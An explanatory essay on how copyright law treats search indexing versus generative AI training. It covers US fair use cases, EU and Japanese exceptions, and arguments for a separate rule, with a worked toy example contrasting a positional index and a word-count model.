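# Search Indexing, Generative Training and the Legal Classification of Machine Learning Models in Copyright

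## What is copied in search indexing and in model training

Copyright gives authors and other rightholders control over the copying of their works. Web search engines and developers of machine learning models both copy works in enormous numbers and compute statistics from the copies. A search engine does this to build a search index, a stored table of which words occur in which documents, which it uses to find documents that match a query. An AI developer does it to train a statistical model, a set of numbers estimated from data and used to make predictions. Courts have mostly accepted the copying behind search, but they are still deciding about copying to train generative models, which people use to produce new text, images, sound or code. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reported that dozens of lawsuits on the point were pending in the United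 States in May 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union had not yet ruled on generative AI and copyright in July 2026, according to de la Vega's *Copyright and AI training* (2026), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The law could put generative training in a class of its own, treat it like search indexing and every other statistical analysis of works, or ignore the type of model and look at a system's output and how that output affects the market for the originals. Which of these it should do depends partly on who copies what, and when.

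### Rights and exceptions

The right that matters most for both activities is reproduction, the right to copy a work or part of it. EU law defines it broadly, allowing rightholders to authorise or prohibit temporary or permanent copying by any means, in whole or in part. US law is a little narrower, because a copy must be stable enough for a person to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine, for more than a fleeting moment. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that rightholders can invoke their rights both when a developer trains a model and when the model produces output.

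Under US law, copying infringes copyright only if the copied material is original expression and no exception applies (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*). Copyright does not protect facts and ideas. Exceptions allow copying without permission for certain purposes or under certain conditions.

Fair use, the main American exception to copyright, is a defence that the copier has to prove. Courts decide it case by case, weighing four statutory factors together without a formula: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the copier took; and the effect on the work's market or value.

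Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of text and data to extract information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A 2019 EU directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for TDM in scientific research. It also allows anyone else to copy works for TDM for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out by reserving this right. Both rules require lawful access to the work. The directive does not mention AI, and de la Vega reports that lawyers disagree about how much of the training process it covers.

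### From web page to search result

Search begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. According to Google's *How Search works*, Google's crawlers download text, images and videos from the pages they find, and run each page's scripts in a recent version of Chrome to render the page as a visitor would see it. Unless the site owner has instructed crawlers not to access the page, this download creates the first copy, which is of the whole page.

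In the next step, indexing, Google analyses the text, titles, images and videos, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores what it has collected in a database spread over thousands of computers. Whether such an index is a second copy of the work depends on what it contains. A list of which words occur in which documents loses the order of the words, which search engines need to find exact phrases. They usually solve this with a positional index. The textbook section *Positional indexes* explains that this index stores, for each word, the documents that contain it and every position at which it appears. To find "to be", a program looks for documents in which "be" comes one place after "to".

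A range of positions is enough to identify the text in that range. *Basic Techniques*, a chapter from another textbook, uses positions 914823 to 914829 in its collection to represent the line "O Romeo, Romeo! wherefore art thou Romeo?"

When a user types a query, the search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. Google says it uses hundreds of factors to do this, including the user's location, language and device. A search engine may also use a ranking model, which orders results by predicted relevance. Ranking scores existing pages and makes no new copies of them, apart from short-lived ones in a computer's memory.

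The results page then shows a link and, usually, a snippet, a short extract from the indexed page. The snippet is also a small copy. It is nearly the only part of the copied text that a searcher sees, and the courts that allowed search indexing relied on that fact.

### From collected works to weights

Training also starts with downloads. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which de la Vega quotes, distinguishes crawling, the systematic browsing of public pages to index them for search, from scraping, the extraction of particular content. The distinction is more about purpose than mechanics, since Google's crawlers also download whole pages. Many AI developers use an existing crawl instead of making their own. Common Crawl, a free archive, holds more than 250 billion web pages gathered over 17 years, and scraped collections such as this one supplied 82% of the training mix for GPT-3,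 an early large language model from OpenAI.

Other developers license material, use their customers' data or turn to pirate libraries. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page, according to the June 2025 *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in a case brought by three authors.

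Developers then filter, clean and combine the data. Filtering for LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images, removed 90% of the initial 50 billion image-caption pairs. Cleaning removes text such as "next" buttons and like counts, and sometimes also the name of a work's author or owner. Developers also merge collections and may repeat the ones they value most, so a dataset can contain the same work several times. Each of these steps usually makes another copy of the works.

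The court in the Anthropic case went through these copies one by one. For each book chosen for training, the company made a working copy from its library, then a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers, then a "tokenized" copy, according to the order as quoted by the law firm Finnegan. Tokens are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Developers need them because a neural network, the kind of model behind generative AI, is a mathematical function that takes only numbers as input. Anyone with the table that matches tokens to text can turn the numbers back into words, so a tokenised novel is still, in substance, a copy of the novel.

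A trained model is made up of weights, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. The training program runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction for each next token with the actual next token, and changes the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "there are few", while other books that open with the same three words push the weights towards other continuations. The program repeats this over an enormous number of passages. Many image generators learn a different task, predicting the noise that developers have added to a picture, but their developers collect and copy the pictures in the same way.

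Training involves further copying. Developers move the dataset to fast storage, and the computers then hold works, or large parts of them, in memory in batches. It is unclear whether the batches stay there long enough to count as copies under United States law. One federal appeals court held in 1993 that software loaded into memory was a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to use it. Another held in 2008 that a buffered television stream was not a copy because each piece stayed in the buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. The question matters little, since the dataset is already a complete copy, and a developer who later deletes it has still made that copy. Most people who commented on the matter to the Copyright Office either agreed that collecting and preparing the data involves reproduction or did not dispute it.

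There is much more dispute about what remains in the finished weights. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the authors who sued Anthropic alleged that its models contained compressed copies of some books. Whether this is true depends on memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training text or images closely enough that someone can extract them.

### Retrieval at the time of a query

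A model can also draw on documents that were never in its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to a generative model, which writes the answer. The U.S. Copyright Office describes two ways of implementing RAG.

A developer may copy documents into a database in advance. The researchers who introduced the method downloaded Wikipedia and split it into chunks of 100 words. Databases of this kind often hold embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. Alternatively, the system may search an outside source when a user asks a question. If a user asks Claude which show won the award for best drama at the 2024 Emmys, Claude can write search queries, and the system can send them to a search engine and retrieve the full text of the top results for Claude to use in its answer.

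Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) copies text whether it draws on a database or an outside source. With a database, the developer makes a lasting copy beforehand, and the system makes another when it puts a passage into the model's prompt. With an outside source, the system makes only the copy in the prompt, though many chat systems keep a conversation history where the retrieved text may remain. In both cases, the answer can repeat some of the text to the user. RAG runs a search but gives the reader a written answer where a search engine would have shown links. CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*, a law firm's summary of an EUIPO study, notes uncertainty about whether copyright or database rights govern the retrieval.

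### Two sentences, indexed and counted

A small example illustrates the difference between an index and a model. Suppose the whole web consists of two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". A positional index of them looks like this.

| Word | Positions in sentence 1 | Positions in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| cat | 2 | none |
| dog | none | 2 |
| sat | 3 | 3 |
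| on | 4 | 4 |
| mat | 6 | none |
| rug | none | 6 |

Reading the words at positions 1 to 6 in order restores sentence 1, "the cat sat on the mat". The same procedure restores sentence 2. Only capitals and punctuation are missing, and a fuller index could record those too.

For a model, take the simplest one possible, a table that counts which word comes next.

| Word | Next word, with count |
|---|---|
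| the | cat 1, dog 1, mat 1, rug 1 |
| cat | sat 1 |
| dog | sat 1 |
| sat | on 2 |
| on | the 2 |
| mat | end of sentence 1 |
| rug | end of sentence 1 |

To write a sentence, start from "the" and pick each next word at random in proportion to its count. After "the" there are four equally likely words, so "cat" has probability 1/4. Then "sat", "on" and "the" follow with certainty. At the second "the" there are again four options, and "mat" has probability 1/4. The chance of producing "the cat sat on the mat" is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and by the same steps so is the chance of "the dog sat on the rug". But "the dog sat on the mat", which nobody wrote, also has probability 1/16, as does "the cat sat on the rug". (Half the time the procedure stops early, at "the mat" or "the rug", and sometimes it runs on for longer.)

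The index contains both works in full, but a search engine that uses it answers the query "cat" with only a location, sentence 1, position 2. The table of counts contains less information. It would be identical if the two sources had been "the cat sat on the rug" and "the dog sat on the mat", so nobody could tell from it which pair went in. But the table generates text, including the original sentences. A rule based on what a system stores would therefore be stricter on the index than on the table, while a rule based on what a system shows would do the reverse.

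The result depends on how many preceding words the table uses. If it counted which words follow the entire sentence so far, the only choice would be between "cat" and "dog", and everything after that would be fixed. The table would produce each source sentence with probability 1/2 and never a new one, and it would hold both works as completely as the index does. Large language models also use many preceding words, but they have to fit what they learn into a limited set of weights, so experiments are needed to determine how close they come to this extreme.

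### Predicting a label and predicting the data

Statisticians also divide models into types, in a way that resembles the legal division but doesn't match it. A discriminative model estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. In a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam". In a ranking model, x could be a query together with a document, and y whether the document is relevant. These probabilities can be used to sort documents but not to write them. For the two sentences above, the probability that a word came from sentence 1 is 1 if the word is "mat" and 1/2 if it is "sat".

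A generative model, in the statistical sense, estimates P(x), the probability of the data itself, or P(x, y) if the data come with labels. Drawing from that distribution gives new data. A language model builds up the probability of a text one word at a time:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The 1/16 above is a product of this form, except that each word depends only on the one before it.

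Every factor after the first has the form P(y | x), with the next word as the label. In that sense, a language model is a classifier run repeatedly. A generative model can also be used to classify, because dividing P(x, y) by P(x) gives P(y | x). People use the same models for both tasks. The U.S. Copyright Office observes that AI companies advertise the same models for sorting customer support tickets and for writing rap lyrics.

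In copyright debates, "generative" and "non-generative" usually describe how a model is used. People use a generative model to produce new material and a non-generative model to rank, classify or score existing items. In a resolution of March 2026, which de la Vega quotes, the European Parliament distinguished systems by purpose, contrasting generative AI with systems "designed to primarily classify or predict".

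## Why search indexing is lawful

Search engines copy whole works without permission, which would infringe the reproduction right if nothing excused it. Courts and legislatures have excused this copying on different grounds in different countries. American courts applied fair use, European judges relied on a combination of narrow exceptions and the presumed consent of site owners, and Japan passed a statute about search services. Training a generative model might meet the requirements of one of these grounds but not another.

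### Thumbnails and fair use

The first leading American cases on search indexing concerned photographs. Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West, sued Arriba Soft, whose search engine showed its results as small pictures. Arriba's crawler downloaded full-size images, including 35 of Kelly's, made a low-resolution thumbnail of each, and then deleted the full-size copies. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the thumbnails were fair use.

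The judges found the thumbnails lawful mainly because Kelly made his photographs for people to enjoy, while Arriba used them to help people find things on the internet. American courts call such a use transformative because it adds a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original. Copying each image whole did not count against Arriba, because searchers could not easily recognise part of a picture. The thumbnails also did not hurt Kelly's sales, because they blurred when enlarged and anyone who wanted a good copy still had to visit his site. Two of the four fair use factors favoured Arriba, one was neutral, and one, the creative nature of the photographs, slightly favoured Kelly. The court left open whether Arriba could also show the full-size pictures inside its own pages.

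A harder case reached the same court four years later. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models to subscribers. Other websites republished them without permission, and Google's image search indexed those sites. Perfect 10 also licensed small versions of its pictures for mobile phones, so a free thumbnail might compete with something it sold. The trial judge thought such competition likely and ordered Google to stop showing the thumbnails.

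In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It reasoned that a search engine turns a picture into a "pointer" to a source of information, and it gave weight to the public benefit. The harm to phone sales was hypothetical because the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone. The ruling therefore rests partly on a lack of evidence. Proof of lost phone sales would have strengthened Perfect 10's case, though the court might still have put the public benefit first.

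Google did not store copies of the full-size pictures. It only gave the user's browser the address of the computer that stored them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not displaying a copy, even if the picture then appeared in a frame on Google's page. That part of the ruling protects linking but gives little help to AI developers, who have to hold copies of the works to train on them.

### Searching inside books

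Google began scanning the collections of major research libraries in 2004. The libraries received digital copies of their own books, and a group of universities pooled their copies in a digital library called HathiTrust, which held more than ten million works by 2014. Anyone could search it for a word. For books still in copyright, the results showed only the page numbers where the word appeared and how many times it appeared on each page.

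In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected authors' challenge to a library database that made the full text of books searchable. The court called creating such a database a "quintessentially transformative use". It reasoned that nobody writes a book so that people can run word searches on it, and that the search results, a list of page numbers, bear little resemblance to the book. It also found that the libraries needed to copy the whole text for search to work, and had good reason to keep four copies, two on servers and two on backup tapes.

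The authors argued that they had lost a chance to sell a search licence for every book in the database. The Second Circuit replied that lost licence fees count as market harm only if the use substitutes for the original. It gave the example of a hostile book review, which may lose an author many sales but gives the author no copyright claim, because nobody reads the review as a replacement for the book.

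HathiTrust also gave the full text to readers whose disabilities kept them from using print. The judges allowed this too, but held that it was not transformative, because offering books to a new audience or in a new format does not change the purpose for which people read them. Courts still rely on the decision. Go Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, an automated list of later rulings that cite the case, includes two from federal appeals courts in 2026.

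Unlike HathiTrust, Google was a commercial company, and its book search displayed snippets of text. By 2015 it had scanned and indexed more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. The Second Circuit again found fair use in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), but this time the result depended on the design of the snippets.

Google divided each page into eight strips, so a snippet from a 24-line page was three lines long. A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, or running it from another computer, brought up the same three. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, which hid about 22% of the text. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted, and it withdrew any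 book from snippet view if the rightholder asked.

The authors' lawyers hired researchers to get round these limits, but after weeks of searching the researchers had recovered less than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces. The Second Circuit held that these pieces were no substitute for buying the book. It added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised a very different question.

The Second Circuit accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. It gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year 1921 in a snippet from a biography and never opens the book. But the student took only an unprotected fact. The authors also claimed the exclusive right to license search in their books, as a novelist can license a film. The court rejected this claim too, reasoning that authors control translations and adaptations, which present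 their expression in a new form, but have no monopoly on supplying information about their works.

The opinion's treatment of the third fair use factor, the amount taken, matters a great deal for generative training. The judges said that how much the defendant copied matters less than how much it made available to a public that might use it as a substitute. If this is the principle, a developer may copy whole libraries as long as the finished model does not reproduce the books for users.

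The opinion also supports a narrower reading, on which Google's copying was justified because it gave the public information about the copied books. Snippets let a searcher see whether a book that mentioned Einstein 39 times was about physics or about the author's cat of that name. The judges noted that someone who copies a work to make points unrelated to it may still have a fair use defence, but has to justify the copying in some other way. An essay about Einstein written by a language model does not usually identify the books the model was trained on or describe their contents. On the narrower reading, the model's developer cannot simply rely on Google's justification.

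### Two services that resembled search and lost

Meltwater, a media monitoring company, ran a service that was mechanically a search engine. It crawled about 162,000 news sites a day and indexed what it collected. Customers paid thousands of dollars a year and set up standing searches. Each result contained a headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening of the article and about 140 characters around one of the customer's keywords.

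A federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York nevertheless ruled against Meltwater in *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* (2013). The judge assumed that internet search engines make a transformative use of what they copy, but found that Meltwater's service did not work like one. Its customers clicked through to the 33 articles in the case only 0.08% of the time, while a report cited by newspapers supporting the Associated Press put the rate for Google News at 56%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the judge conceded that the rate for a whole Meltwater report might be more informative than the rate for one article. But Meltwater had refused to hand over better data, so it had no evidence that it sent readers to the news sites.

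The choice of text also mattered, because news agencies put a story's main points in its opening, and Meltwater always copied that part. One employee recommended telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Google's book snippets, by contrast, depended on how the page was divided, not on which text was important. Meltwater's competitors were already paying the Associated Press for licences to use excerpts, while Meltwater used them without paying.

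In *Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018), the appeals court that had approved Google Books ruled against a service that recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the captions searchable. Subscribers could search for a word and then watch clips of up to ten minutes. On appeal, Fox News challenged only the clips, not the search function. The court found the clips somewhat transformative because they let people find and watch material efficiently, but held that they were not fair use. Ten minutes is longer than most news segments, so TVEyes was in effect offering nearly everything of Fox's that a user might want to see. It was also keeping licence revenue that belonged to Fox.

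TVEyes shows that a court can rule against a service without affecting the search index it is built on. American courts judge each use of a copy separately. They might likewise find that training a generative model was lawful but the resulting product was not, or the reverse if the developer took the books from a pirate site.

### Europe's patchwork

EU law has no general fair use defence, so a judge cannot excuse a new kind of copying by weighing its purpose against market harm. The copier has to show that the act falls outside the rightholder's rights, that the rightholder agreed to it, or that it fits a statutory exception.

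#### Eleven words

The Court of Justice of the European Union set the threshold for short extracts in *Infopaq* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, converted the images to text and searched the text for its customers' keywords. For each match it printed the keyword with the five words before it and the five after, eleven words in all.

The Court held that copying even eleven words can be reproduction in part if they express the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether these did. Single words are not protected, but their choice, sequence and combination can be. This suggests that a bare list of the words in a document reproduces nothing protected, while a positional index, which preserves their order, may reproduce the whole text, and a snippet may reproduce part of it.

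#### Temporary copies

A 2001 directive exempts some temporary copies. The copy must be short-lived or incidental, and it must arise within a technical process that needs it to work properly. The copy's only purpose must be to let an intermediary transmit a work in a network or to enable a lawful use, and it must have no independent economic significance. Infopaq's printouts did not qualify because they lasted until somebody threw them away. When the dispute returned in 2012, the Court accepted that the intermediate copies could qualify. In 2014, in a British case about Meltwater's customers, it extended the exception to the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache when somebody reads a web page.

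This covers the short-lived copies a search engine makes in memory while answering a query. It does not readily cover the index itself, which the company keeps and earns money from. A training dataset stored for months has the same problem, though the batches that pass through memory during training might qualify.

#### Consent by leaving the door open

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached the same result on a different ground in 2010. An artist had published pictures on a website and sued Google for showing thumbnails of them. The court agreed that the thumbnails used a protected right and found no exception that applied. The right to quote did not cover them because Google was not discussing the pictures. But the court dismissed the claim because the artist had consented.

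The court inferred consent from the artist's conduct. Someone who puts pictures on the open web without using available technical means to block search engines has to expect the usual acts of image search, and a search engine may rely on that. The court treated this as simple consent, which makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, and not as a contract or licence, because the artist gave Google no enforceable right. Since the consent came from conduct, the artist could not withdraw it merely by objecting in words while leaving the site open to crawlers.

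Consent of this kind cannot cover pictures posted without the rightholder's permission. In 2011 the court extended it to copies that third parties had posted with permission, reasoning that a crawler cannot distinguish one site from another. In 2017 the court considered photographs that customers had copied from a password-protected area and posted elsewhere. It relied instead on EU law on linking, holding that a search engine does not communicate an unlawfully posted picture to the public unless its operator knew, or should have known, that the posting was unlawful.

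American courts have used a similar idea, less consistently. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal trial court in Nevada held that an author had granted Google an implied licence to store and show copies of his web pages, because he knew how to turn the feature off with a tag and chose not to. Meltwater, a paid clipping service, also claimed an implied licence, but the Southern District of New York held that publishers do not license such a service by leaving their pages open to crawlers.

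The consent argument is weaker for generative training. The German court inferred consent from what a site owner could expect, and an owner who left a site open in 2010 expected visitors from Google, not a model that might answer readers' questions without sending them to the site. The argument cannot apply to books that a developer scanned from paper or took from a pirate library, because the author never put them on the web. It is stronger for a page published today by someone who knows how to block AI crawlers and doesn't. Even then, a court would have to decide that training has become a usual use of web pages.

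#### News and the 2019 directive

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a right over the online use of their publications by companies such as search engines and news aggregators. The right lasts for two years after publication and does not cover hyperlinks, private or non-commercial use by individuals, or "individual words or very short extracts". The directive does not specify how short an extract has to be. A search engine can therefore index and link to a news site without paying for the link, but it risks infringing the right if it shows longer snippets. France's competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for how it negotiated with publishers over this right.

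The same directive contains the TDM exceptions. Read literally, their definition of TDM covers indexing, since a program analyses text automatically and produces information about it, and some European commentators do classify indexing as TDM. Few treat the exception as the main reason that search is lawful. European search engines had operated for two decades before it existed, and it permits only copying and extraction. It could justify the stored index, but not showing thumbnails or snippets to the public. Relying on it would also subject commercial indexing to the opt-out. A publisher who reserved its rights against TDM to stop AI training might then inadvertently withdraw its pages from search, unless the reservation distinguished between the two.

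### Japan's named exception

Japan's legislature passed an exception for internet search engines in 2009 and replaced it in 2018 with a broader one, Article 47-5 of the Copyright Act. This article allows a service that uses computers to produce new knowledge or information to make minor use of published works incidentally to the service. It covers searching for information and its location, analysing information and reporting the results, and any other services that the Cabinet adds by order.

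Whether a use is minor depends on factors such as the proportion of the work shown, the absolute amount shown, and the sharpness of the image. Snippets and thumbnails are typical minor uses. The use must stay within what the service needs, and the operator may not unreasonably harm the rightholder or knowingly use a work whose publication was an infringement. A second paragraph permits the copying needed to prepare the service, so an operator can build a full-text index to show short extracts from the works.

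This reaches roughly the result of *Authors Guild v. Google*, but an operator in Japan can read most of the conditions in advance, whereas Google spent ten years in litigation. However, a service outside the list is not covered until the Cabinet adds it. Training does not usually depend on Article 47-5, because Article 30-4 covers copying for information analysis more generally. Article 47-5 matters more for RAG, whose answers can repeat text from the documents it fetches. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the article can apply to RAG, but only if the answer repeats no more than a minor part of the source.

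| Ground | What it requires | Could generative training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| US fair use | A different purpose from the original's, and no significant substitute for it | Possibly; it depends on whether courts stress what the public sees or require information about the copied works |
| EU threshold for extracts | Taking nothing that expresses the author's own creation | Not for the dataset, which holds whole works; possibly for a model that retains no protected text |
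| EU temporary copies | A transient step in a technical process, with no economic significance of its own | Not for a stored dataset; perhaps for batches in memory |
| Implied consent | An owner who posts work openly and should expect this use | Not for scanned or pirated works; doubtful for old web pages |
| EU press right carve-outs | Links, single words or very short extracts | Not for copying whole articles; outputs may qualify if they are short enough |
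| EU TDM exception | Lawful access and, for commercial use, no opt-out | Possibly, if training counts as TDM |
| Japan's Article 47-5 | Minor use, incidental to a listed service | Rarely for training; more relevant to RAG |

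## The case for a separate rule for generative training

Most of the rules that excuse search indexing are older than today's generative models. Authors, publishers and many European politicians argue that AI developers should not benefit from rules meant for others, and should have to ask permission for training or at least pay for it. Their arguments concern what a generative system is for, what it takes from a work, what website owners agreed to and what legislators expected. Each argument leads to a slightly different line between search and generation.

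### A pointer and a replacement

A search index is useful because it leads people to works that exist elsewhere, whereas people can use a generator instead of the works. If a designer searches for a photograph of a lighthouse, an image search returns thumbnails, and the designer has to visit a photographer's page or a picture library to get a usable copy, which may cost money. An image generator supplies a picture of a lighthouse straight away, and the people whose photographs were used to train it get neither a visit nor a fee.

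The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) says that generative AI competes directly with creators by producing cheap imitations of human work in huge quantities. Parliament adopted it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

The argument also has a legal form. International treaties and EU law limit the exceptions a country may create through a three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Lucchi, in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that generative training fails at every step. Copying on this scale has become ordinary industrial practice and is no longer a special case. The output undercuts sales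 and licences. And developers mostly copy without paying, asking or telling anyone. (The study gives the author's opinion, which is not the Parliament's official position.)

Lucchi's argument rests mostly on the second step of the test. In Lucchi's view, training conflicts with normal exploitation if people use the output instead of a licensed source, even if it repeats none of the original's words. A paraphrase or an imitation of style can therefore be enough. Lucchi relies on a World Trade Organization panel of 2000, which examined a US exemption that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without a licence. Lucchi concludes from it that even an exception with a public purpose can fail the test if it displaces much of the licensing market.

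The best objection to a separate rule is that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. A crime writer who has read five hundred crime novels may write another that competes with all of them, provided it copies nobody's expression. Rightholders reply that no human competitor can produce works as fast as a generative model, and one American trial judge has accepted the point in principle. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) reports that Judge Chhabria, in a case against Meta, reasoned that millions of competing works could harm an author's market in a way that earlier fair use cases never contemplated. Meta still won, because the authors who sued it brought no evidence of harm.

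### Information about a work and the expression in it

Stober is a computer scientist and Dornis a law professor, and their argument starts from the technology. They first made it in a German study, *Copyright law & training of generative AI* (Dornis and Stober, 2024), which a German authors' rights alliance funded. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, promotes a shorter version, *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining* (Dornis, 2024).

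Some proponents of a separate rule for generative training distinguish two kinds of information in a work. Semantic information is what the work conveys, such as the fact that a ship sinks in chapter nine. Syntactic information is how the work conveys it, through the choice and order of words, notes or shapes. Since copyright does not cover facts, most of what it protects is syntactic.

The 2019 directive's exceptions permit copying only for text and data mining (TDM). On this account, mining looks for particular features and ignores the rest. Stober and Dornis give examples from music, where a program may work out a recording's key or tempo, transcribe its melody, or let a user find a song by humming it. Developers train a generative model to approximate the probability distribution of its training data, so that its output resembles that data. Facts about the works are not enough for that,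 so the model has to learn how authors put their works together, which is the part that belongs to the authors. Generative training therefore falls outside the exceptions, and the developer needs permission.

The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view of the process, though it was discussing fair use rather than the directive. Lucchi quotes the Office's statement that models learn how words are selected and arranged, which it calls "the essence of linguistic expression".

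The wording of the directive is the main obstacle. It defines TDM as analysis to generate information that "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Lucchi calls the definition narrow, but quotes it only as far as the word "information". *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope*, a paper from the German research data consortium Text+, argues instead that a language model consists of exactly such information, about patterns and correlations between words. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, has also read the definition broadly, and Stober and Dornis themselves describe the broad reading as the prevailing view in Europe.

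The argument about expression also has an internal difficulty. A positional index keeps the order of the words, so it holds all the syntactic information in a text, yet Stober and Dornis class content-based indexing as TDM. They also class software that separates a singer's voice from the band as TDM, even when it uses a generative model to clean up the result, because they consider separation a form of analysis. Purpose decides these cases, so the argument about expression reduces to the argument about function.

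Their reading would also restrict researchers. A university could no longer rely on the exceptions to train a music generator, and people who had lawfully gathered recordings for analysis would run a legal risk if somebody else trained a generator on those recordings. The European Parliament, by contrast, asked the Commission to make sure that scientific research and non-commercial innovation face no new restrictions.

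### Crawling in exchange for visitors

Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages for free because search results bring them readers, and they can show those readers advertisements or sell them subscriptions. No contract sets out this exchange. A publisher who no longer finds it worthwhile can block the crawler, and the search engine can stop listing the site.

Publishers complain that generative AI breaks the exchange. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that many search engines now use RAG to write summaries from their web indexes. The copy that a publisher allowed in order to attract visitors then helps to produce an answer that may make the visit unnecessary.

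Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, has sued Google on this argument. It claims that its consent to indexing did not cover answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. The argument fits the German thumbnail ruling of 2010, which inferred consent only to the usual acts of image search. A Hungarian court sent questions about the case to the Court of Justice, which had not answered them by the time of the European Commission's written reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

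The European Parliament wants news publishers to control how their content is used after training as well, and thinks RAG should require their express consent. It asked the European Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets, particularly local ones, if the providers "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue". This would require evidence of diversion, but the resolution contains no figures for lost visits. Members also complained that a dominant search engine can favour its own generated answers. The Commission replied that the Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services, including AI, above similar ones from other companies. It promised to examine whether current law can deal with RAG as a substitute for the press.

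Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that developers do not need consent. On their reading, the TDM exception covers training unless the rightholder has opted out, and the press publishers' right does not cover a generated summary that paraphrases an article and uses only very short extracts. A publisher can also block crawlers, although it may not be able to block AI without disappearing from search results.

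The traffic argument also distinguishes services by whether they send readers to the source, rather than by whether they generate text. Meltwater's clipping service wrote nothing of its own, yet its customers almost never clicked through to the articles. The argument also doesn't help a novelist whose books reached a developer through a pirate library, since that novelist never traded anything for visitors.

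### An exception from 2019

The EU adopted its TDM exceptions three years before ChatGPT appeared. Dornis and Stober argue that legislators at the time did not foresee models that produce creative work or their effect on people who make a living from such work. Lucchi adds that the commercial exception was meant to stop contracts from hindering large-scale analysis. Stretching it to cover generative training would turn it into a compulsory licence, which legislators deliberately avoided, and rightsholders would not be paid. The Court of Justice also interprets exceptions strictly, so on this view any doubt should count against the developer.

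Scale also makes the opt-out harder to use. It might suit a publisher that hears from a handful of research groups, but it works less well for an illustrator whose drawings appear on hundreds of sites they do not control. Lucchi points out that no current system of tags can reliably track duplicates.

But the commercial exception was never limited to research, and statutes often apply to machines their drafters never imagined. EU legislators could also have revisited the question in the AI Act, which they passed in 2024, when generative models were already widely known. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, a legal blog post, notes that the Act's recital 105 refers to the TDM exceptions in discussing these models, and that Article 53 obliges developers to observe opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if the exception did not apply to training.

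Dornis and Stober reply that legislators had hardly debated how the technology works, so it is difficult to believe they clearly intended to widen the 2019 exception retroactively. The European Commission disagrees. It tells developers of general-purpose models that they need permission where a rightholder has opted out, which implies that they do not need it otherwise. It leaves the final interpretation to the Court of Justice and is reviewing whether the exceptions still suit the market. Legislators' lack of foresight in 2019 is a better reason to amend the directive than to interpret its exception as excluding generative training.

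### Permission, payment and disclosure

People who accept these arguments still disagree about the remedy. Lucchi suggests moving towards permission by default, with a public registry that the EUIPO might oversee. He would also add a statutory payment scheme, such as a collective licence or a levy on AI output. The two are hard to combine, because a right to refuse lets authors bargain over the price, while a statutory scheme usually sets it for them. Lucchi would phase them in, strengthening authors' existing rights first. The rules would be lighter for non-profit and open-source projects.

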